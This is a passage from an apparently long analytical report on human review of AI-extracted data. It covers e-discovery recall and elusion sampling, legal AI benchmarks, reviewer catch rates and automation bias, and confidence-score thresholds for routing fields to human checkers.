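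British practice is more cautious about removing the human reviewer. In *Gormsen v. Meta*, the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined in December 2025 to require or forbid AI-assisted review. ComplexDiscovery notes that the tribunal had in mind a tool that helps human reviewers under rigorous checks, not one that makes the final decisions.

### Whether a sample is enough

The 3% limit on elusion in the Cerebras protocol, which Twigger describes as demanding, is easier to meet in some collections than in others. If only 2% of the documents are relevant, software that discarded everything would have an elusion of 2% and pass. In the second collection in the table above, an elusion of 3% would mean a recall of about 35%. The protocol requires the parties to report recall, so the other side would see the problem, but they are obliged to discuss corrections only if elusion is above 3%. A limit on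 recall would have been a better trigger for that discussion.

The two-point margin is stricter than the more usual five points. If the parties make no assumption about the elusion rate, it requires a sample of about 2,400 documents instead of 385. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), the parties disagreed about whether to measure recall or elusion and how precise the sample should be, according to the law firm Sidley. The judge in that case later approved the Cerebras protocol.

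Even a large sample can give the wrong answer if it comes from the wrong set of documents. Suppose a company's search terms capture 70% of its relevant documents and the language model then finds 95% of those. A test of the model's output alone would measure recall as 95%, but the company would have handed over only about 67% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron's results are a good reason to worry about the search terms. To address this, the Cerebras protocol requires a separate sample of the documents that the search terms exclude.

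The people who judge the sample can also affect the result. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for Relativity, recommend that reviewers judge each document without knowing the software's answer, then look again at the disagreements and change their judgments if they wish. The second look can correct mistakes, but reviewers may also defer to the software. The paper sensibly recommends logging the changes. If a party also reported recall before and after the second look, its opponent could judge how much the changes mattered.

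A more basic objection is that recall counts every relevant document equally. Cameron, in *Legalweek's GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*, describes a mock hearing in 2026 at which the judge accepted an AI review because of its recall and precision. Cameron called this reliance on statistics "precisely the problem". A review with 95% recall misses 5% of the relevant documents. These might be a random selection, mostly routine emails, or they might include every message in which two managers used a code name for an illegal agreement, because the prompt didn't mention the name. If there were 40 such messages among 800,000 discarded documents, a random sample of 1,500 of them would have about a 93% chance of containing none of the 40.

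Statistics are still useful because without them lawyers could overestimate their searches' success as badly as they did in 1985. But someone also has to read the missed documents in the sample and judge how important they are. In *BCBSM v. Walgreen* (2023), the court provided a worksheet for recording both the number of missed documents and their materiality. Targeted searches for names, dates and events that emerge during the case would help find rare but important documents.

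### Contract review

In contract review, the software has to return particular clauses and values, not just a yes or no for each document. The Vals Legal AI Report of February 2025 compared four AI tools (Harvey, CoCounsel, Vincent AI and Oliver) with lawyers on seven tasks, including extracting data, summarising documents and answering questions about them. LawSites' *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) says the tasks came from large American law firms.

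Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* reports that the lawyers scored 71.1% on data extraction and the best AI tool scored higher. The gap between lawyers and software varied a lot by task. Harvey scored 94.8% on questions about documents but only matched the lawyers, at 80.2%, on putting events in chronological order. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that Vincent AI and Oliver also beat the lawyers on some tasks, but it doesn't list data extraction among them.

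The lawyers, supplied by the legal services company Cognia, scored 71.1%. According to the conference organiser LegalTechTalk, the plan was to grade answers on usefulness, citations, style and format as well as accuracy, so a correct date in an awkward answer could lose marks. The score is a reminder that human contract review isn't perfect either, but it doesn't mean that the lawyers got 29% of the values wrong, and software buyers can't use it to estimate how many errors to expect.

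Vals AI, which tests AI models, ran the study with the research company Legaltech Hub. The results also call for caution because the vendors took part in the project and chose which tasks to enter. LexisNexis withdrew its product from everything except legal research after the report had been written. If vendors can leave once they know their scores, the published results will tend to make the industry look better than it is. The tools tested are also nearly two years old, and current ones probably do better. Vals AI's next study, the *VLAIR* report on legal research, used 200 questions about American law and didn't test contracts.

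In contract review, finding a few important clauses matters more than average accuracy. Suppose a company is buying a business with 400 leases, and 20 of them let the landlord end the lease if the business changes hands. The software finds 16 of these clauses and returns null for the other 384 leases. It is correct on 99% of the leases but misses a fifth of the clauses the buyer most needs to know about. If one of the four missed clauses covers the main warehouse, the buyer could lose the site soon after paying for the business. Slightly wrong rents on 20 other leases would lower the accuracy score more but probably cost the buyer much less.

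These clauses are also easy to miss because their wording and location vary. One lease may have a section headed "Change of control". Another may say, under "Assignment", that a sale of the tenant's shares counts as a transfer of the lease and needs the landlord's consent. In a third, the restriction may appear only in a later amendment. Software that looks only for the usual heading would return null for the second lease, and software that reads only the main agreement would return null for the third.

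Omissions matter less in litigation than in lease review. The rules of litigation require only a reasonable search, and other emails may contain the same evidence as one the search missed. A lease usually contains the clause only once, and the landlord can enforce it even if the buyer's search was reasonable.

An elusion test would help the buyer only to a degree. If lawyers read a random 100 of the 384 leases without a reported clause, they would have about a 30% chance of finding none of the four mistakes. They could reduce the risk more by reading the assignment terms and amendments of every lease on an important site, whatever the software returned, and sampling only the rest.

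## How often human reviewers accept wrong values

A human check helps only if the reviewer notices the wrong values. The share they notice is the *catch rate*. Reviewers *undercorrect* when they accept a wrong value and *overcorrect* when they change or reject a right one. One cause of undercorrection is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Reviewers may also misread tables or misapply rules, as people do when no machine is involved.

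*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment errors in the US food-benefit programme. It assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors AI flags, and tries 60% and 100% as alternatives. Experiments suggest that 80% is about right for simple errors but much too high for others.

### Checking figures from company reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that most closely resembles checking extracted data. In it, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, such as a company's indirect emissions in 2020, and participants marked the figure as correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on similar tables, so that they could control which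 values were wrong.

The participants were paid online workers in the United States, and probably few of them knew much about emissions accounting. They read three screens of instructions, saw two examples and then checked ten tables. The researchers used the first three tables to vary participants' first impression of the AI. They scored only the other seven, in which four of the suggested values were wrong and three were right.

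| Kind of error | A similar error in Brandt's claim | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled digits | A monthly benefit of $2,300 instead of $3,200 | 82% |
| Value from the wrong cell | The benefit for July 2026 instead of July 2025 | About 77% |
| Value that doesn't meet the definition | A day of paid sick leave recorded as the last day worked | 31% |

Participants could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing the figure with the table, but to catch the third they had to apply a rule, such as that a figure must cover the whole company. Most accepted the wrong value even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. A claims examiner, who knows the policy's definitions, would probably do better than 31%, but a claimant checking their own form, as in Fullerton's app, might not.

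Not knowing the definitions also led participants to reject a correct value. The figure suggested for a BlackBerry table was correct, but only someone who knew the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity could tell, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Based on the overall accuracy of about 67%, participants seem to have rejected the other two correct values roughly one time in ten.

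The experiment measures catch rates well, but it can't show how much of the undercorrection was automation bias, because no group read the tables without a suggestion and some participants might have picked the wrong cell on their own. None of the planted errors was a missing value, so the results don't cover omissions such as Brandt's physiotherapy.

### Typing, pay and attitudes to AI

Beck and colleagues also tested whether working conditions affect how well people check. They varied three conditions, each with two versions, and randomly assigned participants to the eight combinations. Half of the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the others. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of a £1.95 fee, if they were among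 the most accurate 10%.

The first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. The bonus made no meaningful difference either, though it was small and most people had little chance of winning it. A larger or more certain reward might work better, but it wouldn't help reviewers catch errors they don't know how to recognise.

Having to type the right value made people accept more wrong values, as Beck and colleagues emphasise in their abstract, but it also made them reject fewer right ones. Overall accuracy was 68% with typing and 66% without, and this difference disappeared in a statistical model that allowed for participants' age, attitudes and other characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to reject anything, with little effect on how well they could tell right values from wrong ones.

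Attitudes to AI made more difference. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate overall, though sceptics rejected more correct values. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain part of this result.

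The experiment also favoured suspicious people, because four of the seven scored values were wrong. Rejecting all seven would have given 57% accuracy, and accepting all seven 43%. In a claims department where 95% of the values are right, the same suspicion could lower accuracy. This evidence doesn't justify an insurer choosing reviewers for their dislike of AI.

Supervisors couldn't have identified the careful participants by timing them. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on a wrong value and 55 on a right one, and the average was 55 seconds whether or not they judged the value correctly. In the model that controlled for other characteristics, however, slower participants caught more errors but also overcorrected more.

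### Errors that reviewers add

Overcorrection matters more when errors are rare, because reviewers then see many more right values than wrong ones. If *e* is the error rate before review, *d* the catch rate and *o* the overcorrection rate, the error rate after review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)o

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Suppose 5% of values are wrong and the reviewer catches 77% of them. Suppose also, as an assumption, that the reviewer changes 2% of the correct values to wrong ones. The missed errors come to 1.15% of all values and the added ones to 1.9%, so about 3% of values are wrong after review. Review has reduced the total number of errors by about two-fifths, but the reviewer introduced most of those that remain.

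The next table keeps overcorrection at 2%, except in the last column, which gives the overcorrection rate at which a reviewer who catches 77% of errors would add as many as they remove. The first two rows use Fullerton's error rates for Vietnam and Singapore.

| Errors before review | After review, catch rate 77% | After review, catch rate 31% | Overcorrection at which review stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
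| 25% | 7.3% | 18.8% | 25.7% |
| 13% | 4.7% | 10.7% | 11.5% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 0.8% |

Review helps a great deal when the model is poor, but when the model gets 99% of the values right, the same reviewer more than doubles the number of errors. An insurer that switches to a better model therefore can't assume that its old review process is still worthwhile.

The formula also shows that a reviewer who does better than another in an experiment can do worse in an office, where fewer of the values are wrong. For example, a suspicious reviewer might catch 85% of errors but change 6% of right values to wrong ones, while a trusting reviewer catches 70% and changes 2%. If four values in seven are wrong, as in the emissions experiment, the suspicious reviewer leaves 11% of values wrong and the trusting one 18%. If only 5% are wrong, the suspicious reviewer leaves 6.5%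 wrong and the trusting one 3.4%.

Making reviewers type the right value may be a good idea when errors are rare. At a 5% error rate, there are 19 correct values for every wrong one, so lowering the share of correct values that reviewers change by one percentage point prevents 19 times as many errors as lowering the catch rate by one point lets through. Reviewers who have to find the right value may also discover that the original was correct.

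The 2% is the least well-supported number in these calculations. The emissions experiment suggests a higher rate, but its participants saw mostly wrong values in difficult tables, which probably encouraged them to reject too many. A clerk checking a typed date against a clear form should rarely change a correct date. The formula also treats every error as equally harmful, though an insurer might accept ten misspellings introduced by reviewers to catch one wrong policy start date. It further assumes that reviewers who catch an error enter the right value.

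Some doctors go further and argue that human review can make a good system worse. According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argues that where AI alone consistently beats humans alone, it also beats the two together. That argument is about medical care, where reviewers often have to make difficult judgements, and it applies less to a policy number, which a reviewer can compare with the page.

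### Doctors who received wrong output

Professional knowledge doesn't reliably prevent undercorrection in medicine. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). This is closer to the catch rate for definition errors in the emissions experiment than to the rate for garbled digits, perhaps because reviewing a message also takes judgement.

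The physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, which is better than one might expect. But doctors may notice a missing warning because they know what such a message should contain, whereas an examiner has no similar reason to expect a line about physiotherapy in Brandt's discharge summary.

Clinicians have done better at catching errors in machine readings of heart tracings. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary drug treatment. The clinicians therefore caught about 75% of the mistakes, similar to the rate for wrong cells in the emissions tables. In both tasks, the reviewer could look directly at the source.

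Reviewers sometimes accept wrong values even when they can see the source. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

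Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases.

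The physicians who received the errors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 20. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the difference on those cases was about 28 percentage points. As Sánchez points out, every physician had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have done worse without it.

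In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the trial shows the effect of bad information from any source, not a weakness specific to AI. Sánchez's review supports them with an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Long before language models, survey researchers also studied this problem in staff who checked codes already assigned to people's answers. Beck and colleagues took their hypotheses from that work.

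The reply is probably right, but an insurer has almost as much reason to worry. If people accept wrong values from any source, the clerks who used to check a colleague's typing missed errors too, and warning reviewers specifically about AI may achieve little. Good recommendations probably also raised the comparison group's scores in the trial, so part of the 14-point gap may reflect help that the other physicians didn't get. Researchers need a comparison with people working alone to show that wrong output makes people perform worse than no output.

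Sánchez describes one study that made this comparison. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers detected a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors, but it is the closest evidence on what might happen with Brandt's physiotherapy. An examiner who sees "null" for earlier treatment may be less likely to find the line on page 3 than one who starts with the discharge summary and no extracted data.

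Better presentation may help reviewers catch some wrong values. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial with 72 physicians in which cues about how reliable each recommendation was raised scores by 7.6 points.

### When the right answer is in doubt

These catch rates all depend on the researchers knowing which values were wrong. In one study, the measured rate changed considerably when the researchers used a different reference standard. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with AI and once without, four weeks apart. The AI was deliberately mediocre and agreed with the public database's labels on 70% of the images. In the sessions with AI, students gave their own answer first, then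 saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same X-rays without seeing the database labels. They judged 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call either way, and they reversed the label on five of the others. The researchers scored the students' decisions against both standards, leaving out the 23 uncertain images when they used the panel's grades:

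| Measure | Database labels, 50 images | Panel's grades, 27 images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Student accepted a wrong AI answer, share of all decisions | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Student rejected a wrong AI answer, share of all decisions | 14.4% | 14.5% |

Over-reliance (third row) was half as high by the panel's grades as by the database labels, although the students' answers were the same. Just over half of the drop came from leaving out the uncertain images, and the rest came from the five changed labels. The catch rate, which is the last row divided by the sum of the last two rows, was 48% by the database labels and 65% by the panel's grades. The benefit of AI was also no longer statistically significant in the main analysis when the panel's grades were used.

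The panel wasn't necessarily right. Its members often disagreed before they discussed the images, and they tended to see more arthritis than the database recorded. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that the conclusions change with the standard, which their data support well. The students had no medical training, so the percentages don't indicate how radiologists or claims staff would perform.

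Catch rates are harder to interpret for fields that require judgement. Nobody will seriously dispute the policy number on Brandt's schedule, so a catch rate for policy numbers can be taken at face value. For a field such as "pre-existing condition, yes or no", two examiners may disagree, and a reviewer who "missed" an error may have read the policy differently from the auditor. The 31% for definition errors in the emissions experiment may partly reflect such disagreements, since Beck and colleagues acknowledge that certain tables were ambiguous. Disclosure review has the same problem, because even experts are inconsistent in their own judgements about which documents are relevant.

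### Rare errors and long shifts

Adjusters, paralegals and chart abstractors work in very different conditions from the people in these experiments. Participants in the emissions study took about nine minutes to check ten values, at least four of them wrong. A clerk working at the same pace would check around 460 values in a seven-hour day. If 1% were wrong, the day's values would include about five errors, roughly as many as the participants were given in nine minutes. Beck and colleagues warn that their task may have been too short to show the effects of fatigue.

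*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper about language models, summarises long-standing findings in psychology that people are worse at noticing a signal when it is rare and when they have been watching for a long time. This probably applies to document review, but perhaps less strongly, because a clerk opens each file, compares values and can take a break between claims instead of waiting for something to happen. The effect may also be partly a growing reluctance to reject anything, in which case reviewers who caught fewer wrong values would also wrongly change fewer correct ones.

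The study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggests that vigilance can fade quickly. Participants supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained defects with no visible sign of failure. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when there was one correct task in between. If a single correct task can have that effect, a hundred correct fields in a row might have a larger one. However, 11 defects are too few for a reliable rate, and checking an agent's work differs from comparing a date with a form.

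Reviewers may not realise they are missing errors. Participants in that study often felt confident after missing a defect, and seeing the results of earlier rounds didn't make their confidence more accurate. A better display may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy.

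AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, cautions that the idea that people review AI output effectively and consistently "does not always hold true". Rarity and fatigue can't be the only reasons reviewers miss errors. The VA's own reviewers reported 100% accuracy for summary sheets, but inspectors found a large share of those sheets deficient, so the reviewers had overlooked common errors.

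A reasonable starting estimate is that adjusters catch about 80% of simple misreadings when they are fresh and see each value beside its source. The rate probably falls over a long shift in which nearly every value is correct. It should be lower still if adjusters have to search a 60-page file for the source, because each check then takes more effort and usually confirms a correct value.

Paralegals more often face the harder kind of error. To notice that software has missed a change-of-control restriction under the heading "Assignment", they must know that a sale of shares can count as a transfer. They know more about law than an online worker knows about emissions accounting, but a paralegal on a large review may be new to the type of contract. Without a test on the same kind of lease, it would be optimistic to assume that paralegals catch 80% of such missed clauses.

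Chart abstractors have medical knowledge and are used to long records, which should help them recognise a wrong diagnosis or dose. Their main difficulty is finding omissions, because the missing fact may be in any of dozens of notes. The study of breast-screening readers suggests that abstractors could even search less well when given an extracted record than when starting from scratch. Those who abstracted charts before the software arrived may therefore overestimate how many errors they will catch as reviewers.

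None of these studies measured how often document reviewers catch errors over a full shift when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used a design that would suit such a test. It gave reviewers short reports on companies' quarterly results, with either no error or one planted wrong figure, such as swapped digits or a number from another company, and counted how often they looked up the source. Its reviewers were AI models, so its results are not direct evidence about people, but an insurer could run the same test with its staff.

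The insurer would plant known errors among ordinary claims, count how many the reviewers caught, and remove the rest before anyone made a decision. It would also have to count how many correct values the reviewers changed. To estimate a catch rate near 77% to within five percentage points, it would need about 270 planted errors, or more if a few reviewers or a few types of field accounted for most of the misses. The errors would have to be as rare as real ones, because errors are easier to catch when reviewers see one every few minutes. At one planted error per 100 values, the test would cover about 27,000 values, which ten clerks could check in about six working days.

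## Choosing which fields a person must check

Clerks who check every extracted value spend most of their day confirming correct ones, and they may notice fewer errors as the day goes on. Many organisations therefore use software to select which values a person checks. This method, called routing, gives each value a confidence score. Values that score above a threshold pass without review, and the rest go to a person. The *accepted share* is the fraction of values that pass, and the *selective risk* is the error rate among them.

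Good routing also makes the reviewer's job less monotonous. In *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs*, Yu, Martin and colleagues (2026) extracted 52 fields from each of 1,100 heart-scan reports at a hospital in Ohio. They checked 100 values with confidence below 0.7 and 100 above it, and found that 42% of the first group were wrong, compared with 1% of the second. A reviewer who saw only the low-confidence values would find an error in every two or three, which is a good reason to stay alert.

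Most of the errors could still be among the values that nobody checks, because there are so many more of them. Fewer than 1% of the values in Yu and colleagues' training data scored below 0.7. If 1% did, and the two error rates held, 10,000 values would include 42 errors among the 100 below the threshold and 99 among the 9,900 above it. The 99 is very uncertain, since it comes from a single error in a sample of 100. But a high error rate among flagged values does not show that the accepted ones are safe.

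### Where confidence scores come from

A language model writes in short pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each one. Software can average the probabilities of the tokens in an extracted value to get a confidence score. Goh and Mueller (2026) point out in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* that some providers, including Anthropic, don't reveal these probabilities. Both work at Cleanlab, which sells confidence scores for extracted fields.

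A simpler method is to prompt the model for a confidence score, usually from 0 to 100, but the scores tend to bunch near the top. Software can also run the model several times with some randomness and count how often it returns the same value. Five runs allow only a handful of different scores, so the count can't separate fairly reliable values from very reliable ones.

Grounding checks whether an extracted value appears on the page. If the model returns "Herniated cervical disc" and those words appear nowhere in Brandt's discharge summary, the value is suspect. A match is weaker evidence that a value is right than a missing value is that it's wrong, especially for short values, since a "2" may appear in a dozen places. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, therefore divides the grounding score by the number of equally good matches, so a value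 with four such matches gets a quarter of the score it would get with a single match.

Researchers often measure confidence signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on business invoices. Token probabilities scored 0.705, stated confidence 0.692 and agreement across five runs 0.744. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Singaporean bank OCBC, tested newer models on invoices and advertising order forms. These did no better, with stated confidence and agreement across repeated runs scoring between 0.54 and 0.74.

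### Errors that a model repeats

These signals are weak partly because they can all miss the same error. Suppose the model returns 6 March, the day Brandt went into hospital, as his last day of work. If it has misinterpreted the field, it may return that date on every run, with high token probabilities and high stated confidence. Grounding won't catch the error, because 6 March is on the page. Similarly, a model that misses the line about physiotherapy may return null every time.

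Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested whether models repeat their errors by asking them the same quiz questions 15 more times. Larger models made fewer errors that varied between runs, but about as many that never changed. Every detection method they tried did worse on the unchanging errors. For one model on science questions, a method that looks for variation between answers had an AUROC of 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the unchanging ones, slightly worse than chance. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, reports a similar problem on very hard science questions. In one set of results, 77% of the answers were highly consistent, and 48% of those were wrong.

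Quiz questions test what a model remembers, so these rates don't apply to documents, where the answer is on the page. But the same problem seems to occur with documents. Jin and colleagues blame it for the poor performance of repeated runs in their own test. In one of their examples, a model gave the time a document was printed as its date of issue, with a stated confidence of 94%. In another, it confused the sender of an invoice with the recipient, with a stated confidence of 95%.

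Improving the score requires evidence from outside that one reading. Kumar's system, ExtractConf, adds OCR quality, image sharpness around the value, and a second reading by the same model with a different prompt. One prompt names each field to extract, which makes the model more likely to invent values for blank fields. The other tells the model to report what the document contains, which makes it more likely to miss inconspicuous values. If the two readings disagree, the score falls. ExtractConf reached an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.911 without the second reading.

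The test set had only 267 fields, so small differences like that one mean little. One of Kumar's headline results also can't be right. The paper reports 99.1% accuracy when the system accepts the most confident 80% of fields, but only about 73% of all fields were correct. Even if the accepted group included every correct field, its accuracy would be about 92%. The 99.1% may belong to a smaller group of very confident values. ExtractConf probably does rank fields much better than the model's own signals, but the 99.1% figure is not a reliable basis for planning staffing.

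Jin and colleagues also combined several kinds of evidence. Their system checks whether the value is legible, appears where that field usually does on similar documents, and obeys rules such as net plus tax equalling the total. It also compares the value with a second model's answer. The AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 0.99. The position check is the most interesting for a claim like Brandt's, because it could flag a last day of work taken from the part of a page where admission dates normally appear. It helps least with an unfamiliar layout, such as the first summary from a new hospital.

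### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, an insurer needs a calibration set, a sample of fields whose correct values it knows. The usual rule takes the lowest threshold at which

(1 + errors above it) / (1 + fields above it)

stays within the target error rate. Adding one to both numbers guards against small samples. Three fields without an error would otherwise look perfect, but the rule counts them as 1/4, or 25%.

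Here is an invented calibration set with a target of 10%:

| Threshold | Fields above it | Errors among them | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 3 | 4/81 = 4.9% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 15 | 16/201 = 8.0% |
| 0.85 | 260 | 27 | 28/261 = 10.7% |
| 0.80 | 400 | 60 | 61/401 = 15.2% |

The rule picks 0.90. If the calibration fields are representative and independent of one another, the selective risk on new documents should average no more than 10%.

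Error rates vary widely around that average. The 120 fields that scored between 0.90 and 0.95 contain 12 errors (10%), while the error rate in the 80 fields above them is under 4%. Rates can vary even more between types of field. In *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026) had four models extract data from 91 research papers. When all four agreed on a simple field, their answer matched the experts' 96.6% of the time. On complex fields the figure was 38.1%, though that covers only 21 answers and some mismatches were only differences in wording. A single threshold for "policy number" and "pre-existing condition" would probably be too strict for one and too lax for the other.

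### Three ways the rule fails

Gurram tested the threshold rule on 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 shop receipts. In each of 40 random splits, Gurram set a threshold on half the receipts, aiming for a selective risk of 10%, and measured the actual risk on the other half. Three problems made this target harder to meet.

The most basic problem is clustering. Gurram found design effects between 1.84 and 2.45 on receipts and two sets of forms, which roughly halved the effective size of the calibration sets. On a subset of 6,901 fields, the selective risk averaged 10.5%, just above the target, and exceeded the target in half the splits. An insurer sets its threshold once, so it would have had an even chance of missing its target.

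A more serious failure occurred when Gurram trained a program on a set of fields to combine several signals into one score, then set the threshold using the same fields. The program had partly memorised them, so its scores looked better than they were. The rule passed 42% of fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong, and the error rate exceeded the target in 95% of splits. Reusing data hardly affected a simpler formula with only a few adjustable numbers, so a team could do it for years without trouble and have this problem only after upgrading to a more powerful score.

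Tied scores caused the third failure. A processing fault had set one of the signals to zero for every field, which left hundreds of fields with identical scores. A threshold must accept or reject all fields with the same score together. The smallest group it could accept had 245 fields and an error rate of 11.4%, so almost nothing could pass at a 10% target. This failure is safe because the rejected fields go to a person.

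Gurram's main repair was to train the score on some of the calibration receipts and set the threshold on the others. The repaired rule passed about 32% of fields, and 9.6% of those were wrong on average. It still exceeded 10% in nearly half the splits, because it controls only the average over many repetitions. An insurer that wants to be 90% confident about its own threshold needs a stricter method, and the stricter methods pass far fewer fields:

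| What the method controls | Fields passed | Errors among them | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average over many repetitions | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| This threshold, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
| The same, with a correction for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| This threshold, if only receipts are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Only the method in the last row rests on an assumption that suits documents. It passed 6% of fields without human review, and in 19 of the 40 splits it passed none. When Gurram also used fully separate data for the score and the threshold, the share passed fell to 0.6%.

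The receipts were unusually hard, though, and only 49% of the extracted values were correct. The model's input was OCR text, without the page images. On a set of scanned forms where 68% of values were correct, the repaired approach passed 49% of fields at an error rate of 9.3%. An insurer with clean forms and a current vision-language model could probably do even better.

The accepted fields may also have been much more accurate than these figures suggest. Three people rechecked 149 of them and found only two errors, or 1.3%. Gurram attributes the gap to the automatic scoring, which had marked some correct values as wrong. Across the receipts, 21% of the supposed errors were actually correct. That explains only part of the gap, since it would lower an error rate of 9.7% to about 7.7%, or 11 errors in 149 fields. The share may be higher among accepted fields, because a confident value that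 is plainly on the page is more likely to be right whatever the scoring program reports. The people rechecking may also have been lenient. Either way, an insurer that calibrates on faulty labels will send its clerks the wrong number of fields to check.

These error rates exclude omissions because Gurram scored only the values the model returned and counted missing ones separately. The rule could therefore meet its target on Brandt's claim even if the physiotherapy went unread.

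### How much has to go to a person

However good the score, routing can't make up for poor extraction. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any method must send to review. If *e* is the error rate before review and *a* is the target, that share is

(e − a) / (1 − a)

In the best case, every field sent to a person is wrong. On Gurram's receipts, where 51% of values were wrong and the target was 10%, reviewers would then have had to check at least about 46% of the fields. The repaired rule sent them 68%, so a perfect score would have cut their work by about a third.

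The same limit applies to the results from OCBC. At a 10% target, Jin and colleagues' method passed 49% to 72% of fields, depending on the type of document, compared with 0.1% to 7.0% for the models' own signals. The 49% was on real invoices, where the models got only 52% to 54% of fields right. Even a perfect score could have passed only about 60% of those fields without correcting any values, so better extraction would help the bank more than a better score.

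Goh and Mueller describe customers who review 1% to 5% of cases by hand and automate the rest. That is plausible only if the extraction is very accurate. If 3.4% of values are wrong and the target is 1%, a person must check at least 2.4% of values, and would have to check more in practice because a real confidence score also flags some correct values. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the error rate before review as well as the share of values accepted without review.

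A threshold can also stop working when the documents change. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another where the model made more errors than the target allowed, and 14 of 16 such transfers missed the target. The tasks included finding names in text and answering questions, so the exact number is weak evidence about insurance claims. But an insurer could detect such a failure only by checking a random sample of the accepted fields, because its clerks otherwise review only fields that scored below the threshold.

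### When a check is worth its cost

The threshold rule treats every error alike. An insurer that knows what an error would cost can more usefully ask whether checking a particular field saves more than it costs.

Let *p* be the probability that the value is correct, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *d* the catch rate and *c* the cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − p)L. A reviewer who catches a share *d* of errors reduces it by (1 − p)dL, so the check pays when

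(1 − p) × d × L > c

Suppose an error costs $400, reviewers catch 77% of errors, and a check costs $1.50 (two and a half minutes of a clerk's time at $36 an hour). If p is the confidence that a field is correct, checking it saves an average of (1 − p) × $308. This exceeds the cost of the check when p is below about 99.5%.

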